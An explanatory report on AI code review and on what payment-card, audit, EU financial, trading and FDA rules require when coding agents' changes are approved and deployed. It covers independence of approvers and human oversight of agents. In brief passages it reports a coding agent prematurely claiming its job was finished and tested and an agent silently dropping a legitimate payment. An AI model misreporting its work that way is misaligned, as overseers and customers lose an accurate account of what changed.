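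At OpenAI, AI reviews every engineer's pull request for security and can block the merge without human intervention, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises an article in The New Stack. The summary also reports that the company's review models reached "superhuman" scores on benchmarks for correctness and security. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering work at OpenAI, argues that people should move their attention to earlier discussions of what a change is for and how to design it.

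This would help with some faults that reviewers struggle to see. If the product manager and the payments team had agreed at the start that two payments count as duplicates only if they share a transaction number, the agent would have been unlikely to hide the second coffee payment. It would not help if the agent misread the agreement, so somebody or something still has to check the code against it.

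Finding a fault improves software only if the fault is then repaired correctly. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code for tasks from a public benchmark, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate problems, but the average score did not change significantly. A firm that measures progress by counting its AI reviewer's comments could therefore report improvements that its software does not have.

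Review by AI systems also does little to spread knowledge among people. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who argues that having to read another team's code and ask them questions was slow but kept people's understanding of a system consistent. A bank needs some of that shared understanding when its payments fail. Design meetings and practice incidents may build it with less effort than asking people to read thousands of small changes.

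### The power to block and the power to approve

An AI reviewer can comment on a change, block it or approve it. Each of these powers carries different risks because the reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

| Power | If the reviewer misses a fault | If the reviewer raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The other checks still have to pass | Someone wastes time reading the comment |
| Block | The other checks still have to pass | A good change waits until someone clears it |
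| Approve | The change can go live without another reader | A good change waits for a person |

A bank can let an AI block changes without giving it authority to deploy them. The main drawback is delay, which can be serious when the blocked change is an urgent security fix, so someone needs the right to override the block. Letting an AI approve changes carries a different risk, because a single fault it misses can reach customers.

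Anthropic's AI review products differ in what they can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review posts findings but by default neither approves nor blocks a pull request. In its training material, the company tells firms to keep requiring a code owner's approval. A newer product, *Claude Ship*, reviews changes, handles fixes and applies the team's approval policy. A firm that buys an "AI reviewer" therefore has to check which of these functions it has enabled.

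A reviewer that can approve changes should consider how much harm each one could do. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) compares an automatic review system at Meta, which takes account of risk, with Guardian, a reviewer in OpenAI's Codex tool. Guardian can approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, but it applies the same scrutiny to a settings file as to code that handles payments. It also gives a yes or no with no measure of confidence, so a bank could not set it to approve only when its confidence was high.

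According to paddo, the Claude Code team does not count an agent's approval as a person's. But when the team's classifier exempts a change from approval, the effect is much the same as approving it. The classifier applies a policy that people chose, so this is a form of standing approval. A mistake by the classifier can do more harm than one by a bug-hunting agent, because no person reads a change that the classifier wrongly exempts.

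People may also review changes less carefully once an AI reviewer is in place. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks catch false alarms, but not faults the tool missed. To find those, people at the firm have to examine a sample of the changes the tool passed.

A reviewer's rejection also has to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from a gate whose decision alters what the system can do next. If the pipeline will deploy a change that the security reviewer rejected, the review is only advisory, whatever the firm's policy calls it.

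### When a second reviewer misses the same faults

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose 100 changes each contain one fault, and each reviewer misses 20% of the faults. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 faults that the first missed, so four get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, and the second reviewer misses 70% of those 20, 14 get past both.

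Each second reviewer misses 20 faults in 100, so the two would score the same if tested alone. But one catches 16 faults that the first reviewer missed, and the other catches only six. To learn what a second reviewer adds, a firm has to count the faults it catches that the first reviewer missed.

Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. In tests on real changes from one software project, paddo found that Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, even at different levels of effort, so running the same reviewer again would not have helped in either case.

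This limits what voting can do. When several copies of Claude vote on a suspected bug, they can reject false alarms, but they cannot recover a bug that none of the searching agents found. They may also reject a real bug, and if all the copies share a blind spot, they will all miss the same bugs.

In September and October 2026, paddo checked the results of 51 reviews in which a second company's model examined changes that Claude had already reviewed. Forty-five of the reviews found at least one real bug, and 29 found a serious one, including a refund that the system counted twice after a timeout. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

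The figures probably overstate the second models' performance. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new, and Claude itself judged which findings were real. All the serious bugs came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug were of one large pull request. Paddo calls the result a signal, not a benchmark, which seems right. The result supports trying a second company's model, which costs little, but gives no reliable estimate of how many faults Claude misses.

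Osmani's comparison of four AI reviewers, described in Understanding Data's *AI Code Review*, suggests the same. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those were flagged by only one tool. If most of the flags were correct, each tool missed most of what the other three found, and all four probably missed many other faults. If many were false alarms, the low overlap shows only that the tools raise different false alarms. A firm would have to check the flags to know which is true.

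Different models still share some weaknesses, as Kelly and colleagues found with their questions, and no company's model passed on one of paddo's changes. People know different things, such as how customers buy coffee, so a person may be a better second reviewer than another model.

Human reviewers can lose their independence, though. An engineer who sees that three AI reviewers have passed a change may read it less closely. And if the person approving the change also wrote the instructions, code that repeats a mistake in those instructions will look correct to them. Reviewers would stay more independent if they wrote down their own view before seeing the AI's findings, but this takes longer, so it makes sense only for risky changes.

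### Approval from outside the team

Some firms also require approval from a senior manager or change advisory board outside the team. DORA's 2019 research found that this slowed delivery and was not associated with fewer failed changes. A board that sees only a title, a risk rating and a short summary is unlikely to think of a case like the two coffees. While waiting for approval, the team may also combine several changes into one larger release, which makes a failure harder to trace.

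The research compared existing firms and did not randomly assign boards to them. Firms with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which could hide a benefit of having one. The research also predates coding agents, so it does not show how well an outside body would review changes written by an agent.

More recent work focuses on review within teams. In a talk on DORA's later research, summarised by InfoQ, Nathen Harvey says AI can amplify an organisation's good practices or its dysfunction. Harvey urges engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review while making releases more stable. The Claude Code team's falling revert rate shows that a team can reduce human approvals without more of its changes visibly failing, although Claude Code is not a payments system.

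This evidence does not settle whether an outside board would help with agents' changes, but there are so many changes that considering each one would be impractical. A board that met for two hours to consider 1,300 changes would have under six seconds for each. The board could do more good by examining the conditions under which agents may deploy, since one bad condition could let through thousands of changes.

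### When a human approval is a real check

An approval is a real check if the approver could find a reason to refuse and a refusal would stop the change. Someone who approves 100 pull requests in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, including the time to work out what the change is for. That may be enough to review a corrected label on a screen, but it is too little to review a change to how a bank calculates interest.

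The approver also needs to know the system and have evidence independent of the agent's own account, such as pipeline test results or a trial version to use. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules and database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code. CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. If an engineer there releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's changes until their record improves.

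Rejecting a change can also strain relations between colleagues. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, recalls from managing engineers that conflict within a team was most likely to show up in code review. Even when an AI agent wrote the change, rejecting it can annoy the colleague who asked for it and has a deadline. Approvers are more likely to reject changes if their managers do not judge them on how quickly they clear the queue.

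A firm can test whether approvers are checking changes by adding some with known faults to the queue, while making sure they can't go live, and counting how many the approvers stop. Counting refusals alone won't show this, because an approver who never refuses may be working with an excellent agent or may not be reading the changes. If approvers stop 12 of 20 faulty changes on quiet days and 4 of 20 on busy ones, the firm has learned that they need shorter queues.

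An approval given without examining the change can still grant permission, but the bank should not count it as a safety check or pay an engineer to give it 1,300 times a week. It would do better to give one standing approval for the low-risk changes and let the engineer spend those hours on payments.

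## What financial rules say about approving changes

A bank can give standing approval for an agent's low-risk changes only if the rules covering the system allow it. For each rule, the bank has to check whether someone must approve a change before it goes live, whether the approver must be independent of whoever made the change, and whether the approver must be a person. Most of the rules date from before coding agents could deploy anything, so the last question often has no direct answer.

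The rules also differ in how binding they are. An EU regulation is law. The payment card standard binds a firm because card companies and the banks that handle merchants' payments require it. An American audit standard binds the auditor, who then tests the company. Guidance is not binding, although a supervisor may well ask a firm why it ignored the guidance. A large bank can be subject to all of these at once, along with its national supervisor's own technology rules, and each of its systems must meet the strictest rule that applies to it.

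### Payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets minimum requirements for firms that store, process or transmit card data, or whose systems could affect its security. Version 4.0.1 would apply to the screen that shows pending card payments if its code could access full card numbers. It might not apply to a program that receives only shop names and amounts, provided the bank keeps that program well separated from the systems that hold full card numbers.

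Under Requirement 6.2.3, a firm must review software it develops for its own use before releasing it, checking for security weaknesses and compliance with secure coding guidelines. The review may be manual, automated or both. On this wording, an AI reviewer could do all of it, as long as the firm corrects what the reviewer finds before release. A tool that posts comments would not be enough if the pipeline deployed the code regardless.

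If people review the code, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions. The reviewer must be someone other than the original author and must know how to review code for security. Management must then review and approve the change before release. "Management" includes anyone the firm has formally made accountable for releases, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore takes three people, and having one colleague read the code before the author deploys it does not meet the requirement.

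Oddly, this means that a bank whose engineers read each change needs a manager's approval under 6.2.3.1, while a bank that relies entirely on automated review does not. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that management approval makes the review harder to bypass. Bypassing is a bigger danger with human review than with automated review, since a pipeline can block any change that has not passed its checks. But the drafters were probably thinking of tools that scan for known weaknesses, so a bank that replaced all its human reviewers with AI would be relying on a note meant for much simpler tools.

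A firm that drops manual review must still have changes approved. Requirement 6.5.1 covers every change to production. The firm must document the reason for the change, its effect on security and its approval by "authorized parties". It must also test the change and have a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. The requirement does not define authorised parties or call for a separate decision on each change. The accompanying guidance recommends approval by "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge", which suggests that the approvers should be people, but a firm can comply without following the guidance.

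Compliance assessors pick recent changes and trace each one to its documents. For a payments fix made under a standing approval, those documents would have to include the approval, the conditions in force when the fix was made and evidence that the fix met them. An assessor might still object that one signature cannot document approval of changes that did not exist when the manager signed. The wording does not settle this, so a bank should get its assessor's view before it builds the pipeline.

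Requirement 6.5.4 makes firms separate roles between production and the environments where they build and test software, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The Council reasons that two people would then have to collude to hide a theft. A small firm where one person has several roles can use extra procedures instead, such as giving a developer a powerful account for development and an ordinary one for production.

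The separation is therefore between roles, and one person can sometimes hold two of them. A bank could give its coding agent an account that cannot deploy, and use a separate program to deploy. That would fit the wording of the rule, but it would achieve little if the same engineer controlled both the agent and the deployment program, because that engineer could hide a theft without help.

Under PCI DSS's customised approach, firms may also meet a requirement's objective by their own methods. The objective of 6.5.1 includes authorising all changes, so a bank can choose how it authorises them but must still authorise every one.

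### The card industry's advice on AI

The PCI Security Standards Council has separately published principles for using AI in payment systems, which it describes as "guidance only". The only item it words as a "must" restates an existing obligation that firms using AI meet the council's standards.

The Council advises against letting AI perform any operation that requires someone to formally accept responsibility, because an AI system cannot accept it. One of its examples is "management-level authorization or approvals". A bank that follows this advice cannot let an AI give the manager's approval under 6.2.3.1, however good the AI is at finding faults.

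Under another principle, AI may create, test and deploy software as individual steps, but "the entirety of the creation and deployment pipeline should not be fully automated". The Council wants a person involved from end to end and responsible for overseeing the process.

Neither principle means that a person must approve every change. The Council accepts that AI can inform an approval decision and carry out the work once someone has approved it. Its example is an AI system that works out which patches a network of machines needs and installs them. A responsible person should authorise this use. The authorisation could range from one blanket approval to a specific approval for each machine, depending on the firm's risk analysis.

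It is less clear how far the example extends to coding agents. A patch usually comes from a supplier that has already tested it, and the same patch goes to many machines. A coding agent writes something new each time, so a manager who approves its work in advance knows less about what will go live. But the Council does not limit the principle to patches, and the AI in its example also makes choices that nobody checks individually. A standing approval for small fixes to one payments screen seems consistent with the advice if the bank has analysed the risk, but an approval for whatever an agent writes would be much harder to defend.

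A bank would also have to show that its pipeline is not "fully automated". Suppose a product manager asks for the payments fix, an agent writes it, another AI reviews it and the pipeline deploys it under a manager's standing approval. A person began the work, another set its limits, and engineers watch the results and can stop further deployments. The bank could fairly argue that people oversee this process. Now suppose the agent searches for faults on its own, repairs them and deploys the repairs, and nobody looks at the results for a month. The standing approval still exists, but no person takes part in anything done under it.

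The Council makes an exception for emergencies. During an attack, a firm may let AI isolate machines or slow traffic without direct human approval, although attackers could try to trigger these defences to shut down a service. Automatic rollback has a similar justification, since mistakenly returning to an approved version is usually less dangerous than mistakenly deploying a new one.

### American company accounts

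Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Section 404 has no rule about changes to software.

Software matters to the auditor because it produces the figures in the accounts. If a program calculates the interest a bank earns on $40 billion of loans, a change that made the rate wrong by 0.01 percentage points would misstate the year's income by $4 million. An auditor who tested the calculation in March can rely on it in December only if the bank controls who may alter it. The auditor would have little interest in the pending payments screen unless its code also fed the accounts.

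To test change-approval controls, auditors commonly pick a sample from the list of changes that reached production and look for the request, test results and approval behind each one. They check that the approver was not the developer. They also check who has the technical access to deploy, because even a complete set of approvals provides little assurance if a developer could have bypassed the deployment pipeline.

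The auditor works to *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard defines internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance about the accounts, including assurance that the company receives and spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. Although this concerns money rather than code, a bank could hardly give that assurance if anyone could rewrite its payments program without permission.

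The standard requires auditors to test a control itself, rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. If a bank shows its auditor 1,500 agent-written changes and no incidents, that is evidence about the quality of the changes, but it does not show that the bank's approval process would have stopped an unauthorised change.

Under another paragraph, a well-designed control is still deficient if the person who performs it lacks the authority or competence to perform it effectively. An engineer who approves an agent's changes to the interest program without understanding them could create such a deficiency, even if every change has a name and time recorded beside it. So might approvers who, like some in the LeadDev survey, mostly check that the code ran and passed its tests.

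With a standing approval, the auditor would have one approval to test instead of 4,000. The auditor would check whether the person who gave it had the authority to do so, whether the pipeline checked its conditions for every change, and whether anyone had loosened them. The auditor could also submit a change that breaks a condition and see whether the pipeline rejects it. This may be easier than judging 4,000 human decisions, because ordinary software applies a rule the same way each time. If an AI classifier decides which changes are low risk, this advantage is smaller, and the auditor also needs to test a sample of the classifier's decisions.

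The auditor also needs evidence from a long enough period to judge whether a control works. A bank that moved its accounting systems to standing approval in the last week of its financial year would give the auditor almost nothing to test.

One improper change does not make a bank's controls ineffective. The auditor must give an adverse opinion if there is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the bank will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material error in its accounts. Approval before deployment helps prevent errors, and other controls detect them afterwards. If staff compare the interest program's output with an independent calculation every day, they might catch a bad change long before the bank publishes its accounts. A bank with strong checks like this has a better case for reducing individual approvals.

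### Advice for companies that use generative AI

Most American companies build these controls on a framework from COSO, a committee funded by five accounting and auditing bodies. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), written for the committee, adapts that framework to AI. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), the guidance came out on 23 February 2026 and applies to all entities. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require anyone to follow this advice.

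Emett and colleagues state in their guidance that change management and segregation of duties "remain necessary", though they do not repeat the usual advice on either. A bank therefore cannot substitute its AI controls for change approval.

They advise giving every AI tool a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. They also recommend treating an AI's output as a claim that needs checking, because it can sound confident and still be wrong. This includes a coding agent's statement that it has finished and tested a job, which the Intel study found was often premature.

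Emett and colleagues list an AI system's prompts, thresholds and connections to data as configuration that needs the same rigour as other controlled settings. If an engineer deletes an instruction that told the agent to ask before altering a database, the agent may do things it did not do before, even though the bank's own code has not changed. Under this advice, the edit should go through change management like any other change.

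Human review can vary with the risk. According to UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo centre that studies the assurance of information systems, the approaches in the guidance range from repeating the AI's work in full to checking a sample when less is at stake. UWCISA adds that having no review at all is the wrong answer. Sampling may leave most of the output unread, so it is compatible with a standing approval if people examine some of the changes that went live under that approval.

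The guidance's examples of what AI can do are a poor fit for agents that put their own code into production. In the programming example, a person uses AI to write code and then reviews it. The example of AI agents working with little human input comes from accounting, and it ends with a package of reconciled figures for someone to review.

### Changes at financial firms in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act applies to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial firms in the EU. It is called the Resilience Act here because its usual abbreviation, DORA, is also the name of an unrelated software research programme. Under the provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 9.4(e)*, firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way, with procedures based on a risk assessment.

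Article 17 of a more detailed EU regulation, 2024/1774, adds that firms must have "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. It covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings. The article is in force. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a correction in May 2025 changed Article 22, on managing incidents, but not Article 17.

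This requirement is stricter than the usual idea of segregation of duties because it also covers the function that requests a change. The product manager who asked for the payments fix could not approve it, even though they wrote none of the code.

The rule's strictness depends on what "function" means. If it means a role, an engineer on the payments team could approve a colleague's change, provided they had no part in requesting or making it. If it means a part of the organisation, as in "the internal audit function", the approver would have to come from outside the payments team. European financial rules often use the word in the organisational sense. Under that reading, Article 17 would rule out review by a teammate, which many software firms treat as sufficient. The phrase "mechanisms to ensure" gives firms some latitude in how they achieve independence. A bank would be wise to ask its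 supervisor which meaning of "function" the supervisor applies.

A standing approval may fit the organisational reading better than individual approval, because an outside team can set conditions more easily than it can consider each change. The approval would no longer be independent if the payments team could edit the conditions, because the people who wanted a change could make it qualify.

Article 17 does not state that the approver must be a person. Article 20, by contrast, requires firms to identify the "natural persons and systems" that use their information, and to give each member of staff a unique identity. A bank might argue that the drafters would have written "natural person" in Article 17 if they had meant to exclude software.

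The lack of a rule against software approving changes is weak evidence that the rules allow it, because drafters who never imagined it had no reason to exclude it. A "function" in a bank has also normally meant people with duties and a manager. If a bank's AI reviewer approves code from its AI author, and one platform team runs both, a supervisor would hardly consider the two independent. A bank that wants AI to apply an approval should have an independent person or committee give that approval first.

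Article 17 is clearer about when changes must be approved. It requires procedures for assessing and approving emergency changes after staff have made them, but has no such provision for ordinary changes. A bank therefore could not let agents deploy ordinary changes all day and ask a manager to approve them each evening. Standing approval avoids the problem because the manager gives it in advance.

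Article 16 separately requires source code reviews that cover static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Firms must analyse their own software this way before deployment. Neither these paragraphs nor PCI DSS requires a person to read each line, so automated tools can do much of the review. Someone still has to approve the change afterwards.

Some smaller firms follow a simpler regime. Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) reproduces the provision that requires them to approve all changes. It has no equivalent of Article 17's independence clause, which a payment firm with two engineers might find impossible to meet. Such a firm must still approve what its agent does, and its engineers can at least check each other.

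National supervisors have begun to add advice. Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, tells firms in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI when they plan a change, and to approve changes before they go live. The paper does not discuss whether AI could give that approval.

### Trading algorithms

Among financial rules, the EU's rules for software that places orders on an exchange are the most explicit about who approves a change. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a "person designated by the senior management of the investment firm" to authorise the deployment or substantial update of any algorithm that leads to the execution of orders. An AI system is not a person in EU law, so it cannot give this authorisation.

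Article 11 adds that a person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made. The larger the change, the deeper the review should be. The designated person can presumably use an AI reviewer's findings, but a bank could not leave the whole review to AI, which PCI DSS might allow.

The regulation does not define a material change. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, tried to clarify the term in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Examples include changing how prices are set, adding a new type of order, moving into another market, switching data supplier and retraining a machine learning component. The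 briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

This definition is so broad that few useful changes to a trading algorithm fall outside it. Changing how the algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones would be material even if the change were one line long and passed every test, while correcting a label on a trader's screen would not be.

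ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested as a whole. The warning is about algorithms that firms recalibrate, but it applies equally well to coding agents. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes in a month, each raising a trading algorithm's maximum bid by 0.01%. Each change looks trivial, but together they raise the maximum bid by about 2%. A bank that lets agents make immaterial changes to trading software would need to compare the algorithm's behaviour with the last version a person authorised, not only with yesterday's version.

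One authorisation probably could not cover many substantial updates. Article 5 refers to the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm, which most naturally means a decision about a particular update. The same regulation requires a designated person to review each material change beforehand, and nobody can review code that an agent has not yet written. A bank could argue that a designated person who authorises a narrow class of updates has authorised each of them, but this would not meet the review requirement. For material changes to trading algorithms, a bank should assume that it needs a person's decision every time.

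The regulation still allows automated trading. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of markets it uses. Within those limits, the algorithm can place thousands of orders without a person approving each one. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The law therefore already lets a person approve a great many automatic decisions at once, subject to limits and a stopping rule. However, that person approves existing software, whereas a standing approval for a coding agent would cover software that has not yet been written.

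The regulation covers independence in less detail. Firms must separate trading desk tasks from those of control functions such as risk and compliance. They must also record who made each material change to trading software and who approved it. This suggests two people, but Article 5 does not explicitly require them to be different. A bank that entered the same name for both would probably have trouble defending it to a supervisor.

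British firms face the same requirement. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) keeps Article 5 in the UK rulebook, where the same wording has applied since January 2021. The chapter's latest update, in October 2025, changed the article on firms' annual self-assessment.

ESMA points out that neither this regulation nor the wider law on investment firms specifically addresses AI. Its own comments are about AI that trades. ESMA tells firms to understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, but does not discuss AI that rewrites the algorithm.

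### Who made a change that an agent wrote?

Every independence requirement depends on knowing who made the change. This is obvious when a person types the code, but when an agent writes it, the maker might be the agent, the engineer who gave it the task, or whoever runs the agent for the bank.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to remove duplicated payments and wants to review the resulting code. Requirement 6.2.3.1 of PCI DSS calls for a reviewer other than "the originating code author". If the agent counts as the author, the engineer can review the code, and the bank needs only one more person to approve the release. If the engineer counts as the author, the bank needs two more people, one to review the code and one to approve the release. The requirement was written on the assumption that authors are human, so it doesn't settle which reading applies.

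The rule's purpose favours treating the engineer as the maker, because people easily miss mistakes in their own instructions. The risk of fraud is an even stronger reason. An engineer who wanted to divert money could tell the agent to write code that looks harmless and then approve it. The agent might refuse, but a bank should not rely on that to prevent theft. The Council wants a thief to need an accomplice, and an agent that follows instructions is not the safeguard that a second employee would be.

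The EU's Article 17 happens to avoid most of the difficulty. It requires the function that approves a change to be independent of both requesting and implementing it, so it does not matter whether the engineer is described as having requested the change or implemented it.

Trading firms have a more practical problem, because they must record "the person that has made the change", and an agent is not a person. The natural entry is the engineer who set the task. If the agent found the work itself, there is no such engineer, and the best candidate is the named owner that Emett and colleagues recommend for every AI tool. The owner should then be someone other than the person who authorises the agent's changes. Otherwise the same person would be recorded as making and authorising the change, and the firm would lose the second person's check without anyone having decided to remove it.

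Training requirements also assume that people write the code. PCI DSS requires "software development personnel" to have security training at least once every 12 months. An agent is not personnel, so a literal reader could conclude that the requirement does not apply to code written by an agent. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that an AI system used to create software may have had no specific training in creating secure software. A bank would do better to test the agent on known security weaknesses than to try to put it through training designed for people.

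A bank should be cautious about treating gaps like these as permission. A supervisor can interpret "authorized parties" or "functions" to mean people without any change to the rules, and might first do so after a serious failure. A safer arrangement adds little work for most software: a named person independent of the requesting team gives the standing approval, and the bank records the engineer or the agent's owner as the maker. The standing approval does not cover material changes to trading algorithms, which go to a designated person one at a time. Card systems also need separate attention if the bank still relies on manual reviews, because 6.2.3.1 then requires management to review and approve each change before release.

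| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | Must someone approve the change? | Must the approver be independent of the maker? | Must the approver be a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS 4.0.1) | Yes, through the card industry's compliance programmes | Yes, for every production change | Roles must be separate; with manual review, the approver can be neither author nor reviewer | Yes if reviews are manual; otherwise no express rule |
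| Payment card industry's AI principles | No | Yes, from a blanket approval to case by case | No specific advice | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 and the audit standard | Yes, on financial reporting and its audit | No express rule; auditors test the controls the company relies on | No express rule, though auditors commonly check | No express rule; whoever performs a control needs authority and competence |
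| COSO's guidance on generative AI | No | Yes, under ordinary change management | Yes, under ordinary segregation of duties | No specific rule on approvers; every AI tool should have a named owner |
| EU Resilience Act and Article 17 | Yes | Yes, for all changes | Yes, and also of whoever requested it | No express rule |
| EU simplified regime, Article 38 | Yes | Yes, for all changes | No express rule | No express rule |
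| EU and UK rules on trading algorithms | Yes | Yes, for deployments and substantial updates | No express rule, but the firm must record both maker and approver | Yes, someone designated by senior management |

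## What medical, pharmaceutical and electricity rules say

Under the financial rules, a firm approves its own changes and a supervisor may examine them later. A medical device manufacturer may need its regulator's permission before changing its software, because faulty software can injure a patient. In the United States, for example, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans. It generally needs permission again before making any change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness.

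### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

Asking the FDA every time suits a device that rarely changes, but works badly for an AI model that the company may want to retrain whenever hospitals supply more scans. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. This resembles a standing approval, except that the regulator gives it.

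The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI-enabled device into three parts, and the 2025 reissue keeps the same parts. The guidance is advisory, though the law it is based on is binding.

The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, the company might retrain the model on new data, extend the software to images from another make of scanner, or adapt it for a particular group of patients. The description should also state how often the company expects to update the software and whether the updates will be deployed automatically.

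The modification protocol describes how, for each change, the company will manage its data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update. It also sets the pass marks in advance, so the company cannot choose them after seeing the results.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe.

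Suppose the plan lets the company release a retrained model if it finds at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 12% of healthy scans. The company has 2,000 test scans, of which 200 show a stroke. The current model finds 184 of the strokes and wrongly flags 216 healthy scans. A retrained model finds 190 strokes but wrongly flags 252 healthy scans, or 14%. The company therefore can't release it under the plan, even though many doctors would prefer it because missing a stroke is much worse than looking at a healthy scan twice.

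The company cannot solve this by raising the limit to 14%, because changing the plan generally requires a new FDA submission. By contrast, a bank manager who finds a standing approval too strict can loosen it without asking a regulator, unless another rule prevents it.

The company also could not use a plan to change what the device is for, such as turning stroke software into tumour software. If it makes a significant change that the plan does not cover, or skips a step in the protocol, it will probably need a new submission before release. Selling the device without one would generally break the law, and the FDA could seek to seize the device or obtain an injunction.

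Minor changes that don't need the FDA's permission don't belong in a plan either. The manufacturer handles them under its own procedures. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, told a 2025 conference that companies still propose plans for changes that don't need a submission, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation.

### Who writes the code

The FDA's guidance covers devices that contain AI, such as the stroke software, whether people or AI wrote their code. It does not cover a heart monitor that contains no AI model, even if a coding agent wrote the whole program. The law also allows the FDA to authorise plans for other kinds of device, so the heart monitor's maker could still ask for one.

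The FDA defines the three parts of a plan by what will change and how the company will make and test it, not by who writes the code. Using a coding agent could still matter, because the protocol has to describe the methods for developing each change. If the protocol describes engineers writing and checking the code, a company that hands this work to an agent may no longer be following the protocol. It is safer to describe the agent's role in the plan. The FDA encourages companies to discuss a proposed plan before submitting it.

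The FDA will also consider plans in which software deploys changes without a person reviewing or approving them at the time, and it suggests limiting what such updates can do. So a regulator concerned with patient safety does not insist on principle that a person approve every change. But these plans are for updates to an AI model within known limits. It is much harder to describe in advance what an agent might change if it can rewrite any part of a program.

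### The manufacturer's own approval

The FDA's authorisation does not replace the manufacturer's approval. Under the quality system rules in force until February 2026, a manufacturer had to review and approve a change to a device's design before implementing it, and record the approval. The current rules adopt the international standard ISO 13485, whose requirements the FDA considers substantially similar overall to the earlier ones.

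A retrained stroke model therefore needs permission from both the regulator and the company. The FDA can give one permission that covers a series of changes. Its willingness to consider automatic updates suggests that the company can do the same, since a manager could hardly approve every update to a device that learns continuously. This is an inference, and a manufacturer would need to show how its quality system approves changes that nobody reviews individually.

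### Software that runs the factory

Manufacturers also use software to make medical devices, for example to control an oven or reject a faulty part. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers this software, and "production" in its title means manufacturing. The guidance replaced a version from September 2025. It applies to medical devices, so a drug manufacturer cannot simply rely on it.

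Device manufacturers must show that the software they use in production does its intended job, and the FDA expects more evidence where a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. For example, the FDA does not consider software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line high risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because that person should catch a wrong delivery. It does consider the software high risk if the software also does the checking.

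The same reasoning would apply to human code review. A manufacturer that stops reading an agent's changes to oven controls removes a safeguard and should expect to need stronger tests. Removing the code reviewer matters less if an inspector would still catch every badly heated part.

The FDA recommends recording who tested the software and when, but recommends approval, such as a signature from someone with authority to sign, only "when appropriate". In one of its examples, software for dealing with faulty products, the function that opens a new case needs a record of the tests but no signature. The function that prompts staff to consider recalling products does need a signature, because a failure could leave dangerous products in use.

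It is less clear whether a manufacturer has to validate the coding agent itself. In another example, the quality system rules do not apply to a debugger, a tool for finding faults in code, that a programmer uses and then removes all trace of before the software goes into use. An agent that loses access to the code after writing it is in a similar position, but one that can keep changing the factory's software is not, because it can affect the devices long after the original tests.

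For devices in the FDA's most demanding approval process, the manufacturer also sends the FDA a "30-day notice" if a change to manufacturing software could foreseeably compromise safety. Other changes can go in an annual report.

### Signatures that belong to one person

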